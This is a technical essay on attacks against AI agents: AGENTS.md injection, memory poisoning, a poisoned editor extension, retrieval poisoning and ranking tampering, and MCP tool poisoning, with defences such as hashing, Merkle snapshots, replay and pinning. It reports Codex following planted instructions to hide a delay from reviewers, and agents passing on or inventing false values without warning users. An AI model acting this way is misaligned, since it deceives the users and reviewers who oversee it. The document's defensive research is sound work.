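NVIDIA researchers demonstrated the problem in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They wrote a malicious code library and a small program that depended on it, then asked OpenAI's Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex started an isolated environment without internet access and ran the build. The library, which acted only if it detected that it was running inside Codex, wrote a new AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of all summaries.

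Codex followed them. It also added a code comment asking any AI system that might summarize the change for a human reviewer not to mention the delay. A reviewer who read only the summary would have seen the user's original request, but the delay and the comment were both visible in the changed lines.

According to an AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. This is partly right, because the library could already run code in the environment and so could have edited the program directly. But the instruction file also lets the attacker use the agent's abilities and position. The agent can adapt a change to code the attacker has never seen, and submit it under its own name with a reassuring description. A crude delay makes little use of this, but a subtle preference for one company's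 products would make more.

Some project files configure the scaffold rather than instruct the model. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* describes three flaws that researchers found in how Claude Code handled such files. One let a project's settings send Claude Code's requests, along with the user's API key, to an attacker's server before the program displayed its warning about untrusted projects. Whoever runs that server can read the assembled context and return any answer. Anthropic has fixed all three flaws.

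### Memory

Memory poisoning means getting a false or manipulative note into the memory M, the store that a scaffold keeps between sessions. The attacker does not need to be present when the agent later makes its decision. The simplest method is to get the agent to write the note itself. For example, in March the clerk's agent reads on a web page that the hospital has approved C for all urgent orders, and it saves this as a useful fact about its employer. In July, when the page may no longer exist, the clerk asks for gloves in a hurry, the scaffold loads the note, and the agent orders from C.

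The note also gains authority as it moves from a tool result into memory. Tool results are the kind of text an agent should trust least, but the agent rewrote the note in its own words before the scaffold stored it, removing the original wording that might have made a reader suspicious. *Agents' Last Exam* describes a scaffold that includes memory from earlier sessions in the system prompt, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can later have the same authority as an operator's instruction.

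Persistence also helps the attacker by making occasional failures last. Suppose a model rejects a manipulative page 99% of the time and the agent comes across such pages in 200 separate sessions. The chance that it saves at least one false note is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Without memory, each failure would affect only one session, but a saved note affects every later session that loads it until somebody deletes it. Compaction creates a smaller version of this problem within a session, since a false claim that is kept in the shortened history also loses its source.

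Memory differs between users, so an attacker who poisons it can target particular users without any extra work. An auditor with a new account starts with an empty store. Even with the correct weights, system prompt and program, the auditor will not reproduce the July order without a copy of that hospital's notes.

### Replacing the scaffold's program

An attacker can replace the scaffold's code instead of feeding it bad text. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, delivered a malicious copy of the extension that developers install to use Claude Code inside a code editor. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected.

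The copy tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. It also sent out details such as the user's name, the working folder and the names of stored credentials, but not the credentials themselves. Cursor reports that the attacker could not have logged in on most machines because the code lacked the necessary administrator rights. In Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the security firm Phorion warns that Macs with remote login already enabled were still exposed.

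The published analyses describe an attempt to get into computers, but no attempt to change what the model read or answered. However, Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user. Code with those permissions could also rewrite prompts, instruction files and saved notes, and these changes would be much harder to notice than a new remote connection.

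The attacker reached the marketplace through a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs models for others. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key, and Fireworks exposed it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key gave access to stored records of coding sessions, some of which still contained passwords or keys. The attacker used these to enter Cursor's internal services, found another credential there, and used it to place the altered copies in the cache from which the marketplace delivers extensions.

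Early reports blamed other parties. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) located the compromise at Open VSX, a public registry that Cursor uses, and raised the possibility that the attacker had compromised an Anthropic employee. Cursor later ruled out Open VSX, and Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that Anthropic told Microsoft its systems were not compromised. Users had no easy way to tell that the extension was malicious, because it had the right name and publisher and appeared in a marketplace they already trusted.

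### Publishing, reviewing, hashing and logging

IT-Online reports that after the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could review every change. A public version history lets outsiders see what was changed and when, and link it to changes in the system's behaviour. Users of Claude Code wanted something similar. InfoQ quotes one commenter who called it deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmark results for an older one, and who asked Anthropic to at least tell users about such changes.

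But the operator may serve a different prompt from the published one, or add a sentence for certain accounts. InfoQ also mentions a user who said the instructions on length were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. A public history could not have settled whether he was right unless each answer also came with a signed hash of the prompt that produced it. Publication also covers only P, so it would not reveal a poisoned note in one hospital's memory or explain Grok 4's searches if their cause was in the weights.

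Review by a second person would stop a lone employee from adding a sentence about a supplier, provided that the production system blocks unapproved changes. xAI's process evidently allowed employees to bypass review. Anthropic has since promised broad tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, tools that make prompt changes easier to audit, and gradual releases for any change that might reduce intelligence. These measures should catch more mistakes, but they are weaker against a deliberate change that doesn't affect test scores, since an agent can write excellent code and still recommend one company's database too often.

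Reviewers also miss problems, and the deletion bug got past several of them. When Anthropic later had its own models review the same code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could see all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Reviewers should also read the change itself rather than rely on a summary, because, as NVIDIA's demonstration shows, the summary may come from an agent that has been following the attacker's instructions.

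The scaffold can keep a list of hashes of approved instruction files and refuse to load any other. It has to compute each file's hash when it reads the file. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the library created AGENTS.md during the build and outside version control, so a check of the stored project beforehand would have found nothing wrong. The list also has to cover every file. OpenSourceMalware found that the attacker had changed a single file in the Claude Code extension by putting 66 lines in front of the normal code. The main program inside was the official one, so a check that hashed only that program would have passed the package.

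For the program as a whole, Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends verifying signatures, keeping to proven versions, and waiting a short time before installing new ones. If the editor had required Anthropic's signature on the complete package, it would probably have detected the altered extension. A one-day wait would also have protected every user, since Cursor withdrew the copy after 11 hours. But waiting helps only if someone else installs the update early and notices the problem. It also delays urgent security fixes. Thoughtworks recommends a faster route for those, but an attacker may be able to use it by presenting a malicious update as a fix.

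Memory has no fixed hash, so the scaffold can instead record when the agent wrote each note and what it had been reading at the time. In the glove example, this would connect the July order to the web page from March. Someone still has to look at the record, and it does not show whether the note is true.

A log of the full context, exactly as the model received it, covers more than any of these checks. It would contain the edited Grok prompt, the text of the malicious AGENTS.md and the false note about C. It should also record the settings, because otherwise a change in reasoning effort would leave no trace. Missing text is harder to detect because the log shows only what the scaffold sent, so an auditor also needs the material the scaffold had to choose from. Most of the assembly is done by ordinary code, so the auditor can run the approved version on the same inputs and check whether it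 produces the same context. Compaction is an exception if a model writes the summary, because two summaries may differ without any tampering. The auditor then has to check whether important facts, such as the two cheapest quotes, have disappeared.

If the model provider records each context it receives, this guards against false logs from an altered scaffold, unless the provider is dishonest. Keeping full logs is also dangerous, because they contain whatever users and agents have typed or read. The attack on Cursor's marketplace began with a collection of old session records like these. An operator can reduce the risk by removing passwords before storage, or by keeping only a signed hash of each context and leaving the full text with the customer, who can produce it if a dispute arises.

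## Retrieval: altered documents, altered indexes and altered rankings

A full log of the context shows which documents a model read, but not why the system chose them over others. In the hospital's purchasing agent, the retrieval software makes that choice. Someone can influence the choice by planting a document, altering the index the software searches, or changing how it ranks the results.

### How the system picks passages

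The system first splits each document into passages, often of about 100 words. An embedding model, a separate neural network with weights of its own, turns each passage into its embedding, a list of numbers also called a vector. The index stores these vectors with the text. When a query arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

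sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ × ‖e_d‖)

Here e_q is the query's vector and e_d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Real vectors contain many more numbers; *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) uses 384 per passage. Some systems leave out the division, so a longer vector can also raise a passage's score.

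The system sorts the passages by score and puts the top k into the context. Between these steps, many systems use a second model, called a reranker, which reads the query together with each high-scoring passage and makes the final selection.

### Planting a passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) started much of the research on planted passages. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering from retrieved text. According to the paper, a planted passage works only if the system retrieves it and it changes the model's answer.

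An attacker needs very little text to fill every retrieval slot. If the system retrieves five passages per query (k = 5), five malicious passages can take all the slots, even though they make up only 0.0005% of a collection of a million.

Zou and colleagues used three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, and chose 100 factual questions for each. A language model invented a wrong answer to each question and wrote five short passages supporting it. The researchers put the question at the start of each passage to make the passage's vector similar to the query's. With k = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

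Two comparisons on the first collection show that both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only the question, the system retrieved it every time but gave the wrong answer 3% of the time. When they planted the false passages without the question, those passages took 48% of the slots, and the attack's success rate fell to 69%.

This design favours the attacker because five planted passages can fill all five slots, leaving the model with no accurate text. The attack succeeded less often when Zou and colleagues raised k, the number of passages retrieved, above five. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, the success rates were 72%, 58% and 52%.

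*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) made the attacker's task harder by allowing only one planted text per question. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, then tested a single planted text among ten retrieved passages. The test used GPT-5-mini throughout and 921 questions for which the system normally retrieved the correct evidence. One version of the planted text stated the wrong answer, and the other also claimed that sources giving the right answer were out of date.

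The table shows how often each system gave the planted answer. It includes only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and for which it then retrieved the planted passage.

| System | Plain false passage | Passage calling other sources outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Searches once, then answers | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| One model per passage, followed by a debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
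| Program-like reading of about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The system in the last row did best, but Korn can't separate the benefit of its reading method from the effect of seeing so much genuine text. The debating system also failed to answer 41.4% of the questions when there was no attack, which Korn thinks may be partly due to his reimplementation. The plain false passage had a further disadvantage that the table doesn't show, because the systems that retrieved ten passages at a time found it for only about 61.5% of questions, compared with nearly 100% for the crafted one.

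Korn's systems had no reranker, a step that Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found makes a large difference in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. In a system that only retrieved and answered, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 84–93% of the time, depending on the collection and the model. When they also split documents into smaller chunks and added a reranker, it succeeded only 12–17% of the time. Splitting can separate the text that gets a poisoned document retrieved from the text that contains the false claim, and rerankers tend to rank passages higher when they answer the question on their own.

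However, an attack that Nie and colleagues designed for such systems succeeded 89–96% of the time. It makes each chunk of the document persuasive by itself, and the attacker needs a similar reranker to practise on. Four published defences lowered its success only to 65–86%. A reranker therefore protects much less against an attacker who knows how the system works than against one who copies an old method. The chunks in these tests were at most 512 characters, or roughly 80 words, so the older attack may do better in systems that keep longer passages together.

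### Agents that search the web

An outsider who wants to poison a private collection first has to get a document into it. Web pages are easier to reach, and Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, showed that an attacker may be able to add to an existing page instead of creating a new one. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a report with citations. Their searches vary, but for related questions they repeatedly find the same Reddit threads, videos and other pages with user contributions, and anyone can comment on many of these pages.

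The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents. Their software intercepted the search results, leaving the live web unchanged, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page. The altered snippet reached the agents in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs named the invented product or business. For one of the agents, Co-STORM, 30.7% of all reports named it.

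The attack's success varied widely by topic. Agents that saw the altered text recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in at least two thirds of cases, but an unknown cryptocurrency in at most 30%. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the attack might succeed less often on a newer model. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false content. They found that pages with user contributions supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but 0.4% in those of OpenAI's product.

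Zhang and colleagues also report that a Reddit community on medical supplements changed its moderation after realising that people were posting there to influence AI answers. In a simulation with 460 questions like those asked there, altering a single page led the agent to recommend a non-existent compound about 10% of the time.

Repeated searching helps an agent find sources that contradict a planted claim, which may be why Korn's agent did better than the system that searched only once. But *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists an attack that exploits repeated searching, in which a document the agent reads early can influence the questions it asks and the searches it runs next.

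### Filters for planted text

Many proposed defences score each retrieved passage and block the suspicious ones. Their published results are often excellent, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that these results depend heavily on how researchers build the test passages. In at least 8 of 21 published evaluations, the planted text contained the target question word for word, as in PoisonedRAG, although a real attacker can leave the question out.

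Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the original PoisonedRAG passages and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of them, and the share that got past RAGuard, a filter they rebuilt from its published description, rose from 19% to 76%. In another test, they padded planted medical texts with meaningless shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. One stage of the TrustRAG filter caught all of these texts before the padding but missed 83% afterward.

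Filters also block genuine documents, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report how often this happens at the setting the filter would use in practice. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard blocked about 10% of clean documents. If its errors are independent and each query retrieves ten genuine passages, it will discard at least one of them for about 64% of queries. An attacker could also try to make a filter block a competitor's documents.

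### What an insider can change

An outsider has to put false or slanted text where the system will find it, but an insider who controls the search can, for example, favour one supplier without adding any text.

Suppose the hospital's agent searches for surgical gloves with k = 3. The collection contains price lists from suppliers A and B, a brochure from C, and an independent test report that found C's gloves tear easily. An employee adds 0.04 to the score of anything published by C.

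| Document | True score | Rank | Altered score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's price list | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 |
| B's price list | 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Test report on C's gloves | 0.79 | 3 | 0.79 | 4 |
| C's brochure | 0.77 | 4 | 0.81 | 2 |

The agent now reads C's brochure instead of the report that criticizes C. The report is still in the collection and every document there is genuine, so a filter for planted text would find nothing.

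The employee could get the same result by altering the brochure's stored vector instead of the ranking code. A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 39.6 degrees, and 0.81 to about 35.9, so turning the vector less than four degrees towards the query is enough. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) studies this kind of attack, in which altered vectors accompany text that reviewers have approved, so reviewing the text again does not reveal the change. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) describes an attack that both moves document vectors towards the target query and puts those documents first in the index, so that they outrank others when scores are close.

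Attackers can also target the embedding model. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a manipulated retriever can redirect whole classes of queries even if the index is clean. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a backdoored retriever that returns the attacker's passages when a query contains the trigger. The tampering is in the retriever's weights, so an auditor who examines only the model that writes the answer will miss it.

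Finally, an insider can let the search run correctly and alter its results afterwards. *In RAG We Trust?* considers a compromised cache or serving layer that rewrites passages after the search and before they enter the prompt. Checking the index and the ranking would not reveal this tampering.

Altered rankings have a well-known precedent in web search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in its search results, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) upheld the decision. According to the legal analysis *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, Google displayed its own service in boxes at the top of the page, while a change to the search algorithm moved rival services down. Users could see those boxes and rivals could look up their own positions, whereas neither the clerk nor a glove supplier can normally see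 the ranking inside a purchasing agent.

### Checking the collection

Source provenance is a record of who supplied each document, when, and who approved it. It lets the hospital keep out strangers' documents by accepting price lists only from registered suppliers. It doesn't help if a registered supplier lies or an approved website is hacked. On the open web, strict source rules can also lower the quality of the output. Zhang and colleagues could stop their attack by dropping all pages with user contributions, but the reports became worse.

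A signed snapshot fixes the contents of the collection at a given time. The operator computes a hash of each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. For four records with hashes h1 to h4, the result is

root = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

This last hash is called the Merkle root. Changing, adding or removing any record changes the root, so a signature on the root covers the whole collection. The operator can prove that a record belongs to the snapshot by showing only the hashes along its path to the root, which number 20 for a million records. The root can also go into a configuration manifest, a signed list of all the parts of the deployed system.

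Each record has to include the passage's vector as well as its text and source, or the altered brochure will pass. *Signed but Steerable* points out that even then, the signature gives no protection if the signer or the program that wrote the vectors was already compromised. An auditor can therefore recompute the vectors from the text, but it is hard to decide how much difference to allow, because machines may round numbers differently. The altered brochure vector in the example has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the correct one, so a check that accepts anything above 0.99 would approve it. *Signed but Steerable* shows that exact checks work more reliably across machines if the system first rounds vectors to coarse codes, which usually removes small rounding differences.

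An operator who wanted to favour C only at certain hospitals could keep a second index for them. Recording the root with every answer makes this harder to hide, because hospitals that should share a collection can compare their roots.

### Checking the search

A snapshot can be valid even if someone has tampered with how the system searches it. The boost of 0.04 is in the ranking code, so it does not change the Merkle root. To detect the boost, an auditor needs a log of each search and a way to rerun the search.

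The log should contain the query, its vector, the snapshot's root, the passages that went into the context, and the scores of the candidates ranked just below the cutoff. If the log ended at rank 3, the test report on C's gloves would not appear in it. Hashing each passage as it enters the context and comparing the hash with the record in the snapshot exposes any rewriting after the search.

To replay a query, the auditor builds an independent index from the same snapshot, using an embedding model from a trusted source and the published ranking rules. In the glove example, the replay returns A's price list, B's price list and the test report, while the log shows A's price list, C's brochure and B's price list. A single difference like this may not be tampering, because many large indexes use approximate search, which saves time by skipping parts of the collection. Approximate search is much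 less likely to explain a series of differences that nearly all favour C. The auditor should replay real queries from the hospitals, since the boost may apply only to queries from those hospitals.

Replay works best against insiders who alter vectors, rankings or the embedding model. It does not detect a passage that an outsider planted before the snapshot, because the independent index retrieves the same passage. To detect it, someone has to check whether the document is true, or at least where it came from.

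An operator may refuse to give an auditor the whole collection, which could include patient records or confidential prices. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search service that publishes a commitment to each snapshot, similar in purpose to a signed root. If a customer challenges a result, the service produces a mathematical proof that the k results are exactly what the published search procedure returns on that snapshot. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it does not reveal the underlying data, so it would expose the hidden boost without revealing the hospital's files. But the proof starts from the query's vector, so it would not by itself detect an altered embedding model that produced the wrong vector. It also cannot establish whether the documents are trustworthy.

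### Why live web search resists snapshots

All of these checks depend on a fixed collection that somebody can copy, which an agent searching the live web doesn't have. The search company owns the index, changes it continually and does not publish its ranking rules, so the agent's operator can't sign a snapshot of it or rebuild it. Other tools that return outside text raise the same problem.

Repeating a search later is a weak test for tampering, because the results can differ even when nobody has tampered with the system. Zhang and colleagues report that agents generate different searches from one run to the next, and that the search engine also changes its ranking. Their three agents used the same search service, but the sets of user-contributed pages that recurred for each agent overlapped by only 13–20%. With commercial agents, outsiders see only the pages that the agent's report cites,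 but uncited pages can also influence it.

An operator can save every page as the agent received it, along with the search query, the time and the page's position in the results. This would preserve a planted comment even if its author deleted it the next day, but it would not show which pages the search engine would have returned without tampering.

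## The tool layer: poisoned descriptions and falsified results

Besides web search, the hospital's purchasing agent might have a price lookup, an email program and an order form, each from a different company. The model receives only the description somebody wrote for each tool and the text that each call returns, not the tool's code.

### How a model uses a tool

Anthropic introduced MCP, the common standard for connecting tools to models, in November 2024. aicentral's *The Model Context Problem* reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted it and that the Linux Foundation now governs it. A program that provides tools is called an MCP server, and the scaffold contains a client that connects to it. The server can run on the user's machine or remotely on someone else's.

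Before the model calls a tool, the client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the scaffold adds their descriptions to the context. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, notes that some clients ask the user to approve each call before sending it. The tool's result comes back as text, which the model uses in its answer.

Nothing in this exchange verifies that the description matches the code or that the result is true. An attacker can hide instructions in a description, change a tool after the user has approved it, write one tool's description so that it changes how the AI system uses another, or falsify a result. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the security company Invariant Labs described the first three as tool-poisoning attacks, calling a change after approval a "rug pull" and interference with another tool "tool shadowing".

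### Instructions hidden in a description

Users often see little more than a tool's name, while the model reads the whole description. The description of a price lookup could include an instruction to treat C as the hospital's preferred supplier. This instruction can influence the agent even if it never calls the tool, because the scaffold loads every description in advance. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that security checks on tool calls therefore come too late.

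In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such instructions work. They wrote 1,348 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total (the paper's breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497 cases). Each case added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones and gave the model a harmless request, such as creating a file. The attack succeeded if the model followed the hidden instruction by writing a call to a genuine tool, for example to read a private key.

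The average attack success rate was 36.5% across 20 agents, which differed in their model or reasoning setting. The rate was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%, and lowest for Qwen3-14b with reasoning switched off, at 5.1%. Agents rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones are far more resistant. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attacks, using 11 agent frameworks and one plain model interface. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.4% for GPT-5.5, but 44.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

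Shaikh and Montaruli also ran a server that recorded what reached the attacker. It received the planted secret in 12.1% of the successful attacks and a request without the secret in another 23.0%. For the rest, the only evidence of success is a tool call, partly because many of the attacker's tools in the test recorded the call but sent nothing.

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and suggested that this was because such models follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%. The 2026 results are more mixed. Anthropic's newest models did best, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%). Shaikh and Montaruli think each developer's safety training matters more than a model's size or age. They warn that their attacks build on published techniques,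 so similar attacks may have appeared in some models' training.

These low rates may not carry over to commercial favouritism, because the main test was whether a model would send secrets to a stranger. A safety-trained model has good reason to refuse that, but a sentence recommending C looks like ordinary advertising. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to this case. It studied tools that web pages offer to agents and measured how often an agent called the attacker's tool. In one attack that relied on the wording of the tool's description, GPT-5.4 called it 55% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 50%, although Opus 4.6 never called it in several other wording attacks.

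### A tool that changes after approval

A tool that is harmless when a user approves it may change later. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a live example from August 2026. Someone was distributing an MCP server called productivity-suite through proposed code changes on GitHub. It offered text formatting and summarization. After a client made three tool calls, the server changed its tool descriptions to direct the agent to look for passwords, keys and similar secrets.

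The Postmark incident of September 2025 involved a change to a tool's code. An independent developer had published an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. A Postmark employee had a separate project with the same name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* relays the security firm Koi Security's findings that the first fifteen versions did only what they were supposed to do, but version 1.0.16 added a line that copied every email to the independent developer's own server.

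The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that the change affected 300 organizations, a rough guess based on how many downloaders were actively using the package. The developer deleted it from the public registry after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

The tampering in this case was in the tool's code, so it worked without deceiving a model. An agent could choose the right tool, call it correctly and send the email to the right person, and the code would still send a copy elsewhere, with no sign of it in a log of the model's context.

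### One tool's description altering the use of another

The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so a sentence in one can change how the model uses another tool. For example, a currency converter's description could contain a rule that urgent orders go to supplier C. The agent would then enter supplier C on the hospital's genuine order form. The converter never runs, and the record shows a normal call to a trusted tool.

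Every attack in MCPTox worked through a genuine tool like this. The most effective type changed one argument of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. The two types that made the model call a different tool succeeded 36.7% and 26.7% of the time. A changed argument is probably harder for the model to recognize as an attack because the call still fits the user's request.

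An attacker can also give a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses to register two tools with the same name. This stopped 14 of the 45 attacks before they reached the model and lowered the overall success rate to 16.6%, compared with 23–26% in most other frameworks. The protection was accidental, and none of the frameworks checked descriptions for poisoning.

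### Falsified results

A false tool result can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. Suppose a hospital's agent is buying a box of gloves. Supplier A charges $4.10, B $4.30 and C $4.60, but a tampered price tool adds 60 cents to A's and B's prices. The agent sees $4.70, $4.90 and $4.60, and orders from C. Its reasoning is correct, and C's invoice will match the quote, so the hospital has no reason to look up A's real price.

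An injected instruction is easier to notice than a falsified result, such as a price of $4.70, because it contains a command, often with the name of another tool or a web address unrelated to the user's request. Models can learn to refuse such text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description.

Software that scans tool results for instructions won't find a false price either, and some of it is unreliable even at detecting instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that one detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool results in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. Other detectors flagged almost none of the harmless tool results.

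Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models falsified results from three kinds of tool. In the search test, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. On average, models adopted the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. The models also adopted 40.1% of false claims in another model's summaries and 35.5% of altered calculations.

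Some of this trust is reasonable. People give agents a search tool because the model's own knowledge may be out of date. But the models adopted the false answer 56.4% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. They rejected absurd results more often, though they still accepted 12.6% of unrelated answers, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a smaller set of search questions. All four adopted about half of the plausible false answers. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, attacks through poisoned descriptions succeeded less than 2% of the time against Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The two studies used very different tasks, but the gap suggests that resistance to injected instructions gives little protection against false facts.

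Agents sometimes notice that something is wrong and still don't tell the user. Yang and colleagues found reasoning records in which a model questioned a result, and even mentioned the correct answer, before giving the user the false one without a warning.

Even when a tool works correctly, someone can alter its result on the way back to the agent. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested this by putting a proxy, a program that passes messages along, between agents and their data-analysis tools. The proxy changed numbers or attached them to the wrong names but left the source data alone. On 118 tasks with a GPT model, success fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, depending on the framework. The source tables had at most 12 rows, so the agents could easily have found the right answers by reading them.

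An attacker may not need to invent a value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes tests in which a tool reported success but returned no usable value. When a redaction marker had replaced the value, agents made one up in 30–47% of cases, depending on the set-up. When the tool reported an error, they did so in at most 1.2% of cases. An attacker who wanted to hide A's price could therefore replace it with a redaction marker and mark the call as successful.

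### Ox Security's survey

Security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its *Plug and Pray* report, published in November. Infosecurity Magazine gives the report's main figures. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged. Because this figure covers only flagged servers, it can't be used to estimate how many MCP servers overall are poisoned.

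Ox also reports that 67% ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where outsiders could not verify the code. It is unclear whether this refers to all the MCP servers or only the flagged ones. Ox reports that 82% of malicious components were already malicious in the first version it observed. Ox benefits commercially from concern about such risks, and its figures need independent confirmation. But if the 82% figure is roughly right, the Postmark package, which began with fifteen clean versions, is the less common case.

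### The protocol or its implementers

In April 2026 Ox accused Anthropic of building a systemic vulnerability into MCP. Ox objected to the official software kits for building MCP programs, which would run any operating-system command that reached a certain setting, even if no working MCP server started. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Ox's argument that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find and fix a flaw in kits they trust.

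Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user had to explicitly approve the file change. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with this type of connection, and said that developers were responsible for securing their code.

Shaikh and Montaruli got similar answers when they reported problems with tool definitions. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said the application should protect users from rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. The developers of LangChain, a popular agent framework, said their library was supposed to pass on information exactly as it received it. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The vendors rejected all five reports, although deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

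MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 has not settled the matter. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves even more of the enforcement to developers and the machines at either end.

Anthropic's answer is reasonable where a user reads and understands a change before approving it. It is much weaker for agents whose users approve everything, a habit that Beretta and colleagues describe. The maintainers' advice to review tool calls also does little against a false price, because the call is normal. But no protocol can determine whether a supplier's price is true. It would be sensible for the shared software to detect changed definitions, which requires no judgement about their content, and for operators to decide which servers to trust and which facts to verify.

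### Pinning definitions

To pin a tool, the scaffold stores a hash of its definition when someone approves it:

h = H(name, description, argument list)

It recomputes the hash whenever it receives the definition, and blocks the tool if the hash has changed. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that includes this kind of integrity check, and Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a working program that pins descriptions when a user first trusts a server.

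A daily scan that only lists the tools would miss productivity-suite, because that server didn't change its descriptions until after three calls. So the scaffold has to check every definition before it enters the context, including any that arrive mid-session.

As with a weight file, a matching hash means little if the tool was already malicious when the scaffold recorded its hash. Alfred and Bob (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own scanner in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, so the scanner also searches the text for suspicious patterns. It caught all 20 poisoned tools in their test and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools. A simpler scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested on their 45 attacks caught only 20 and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The attacks it missed included instructions in other languages and instructions phrased as company policy.

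Hash checks can also miss shadowing, in which a newly added tool interferes with an old one while every definition still matches its approved hash. The hospital can pin the complete set of tools and review the set again whenever it adds a server. It can also load only the tools a task needs, so that a currency converter's description is not in the context when the agent places a domestic order.

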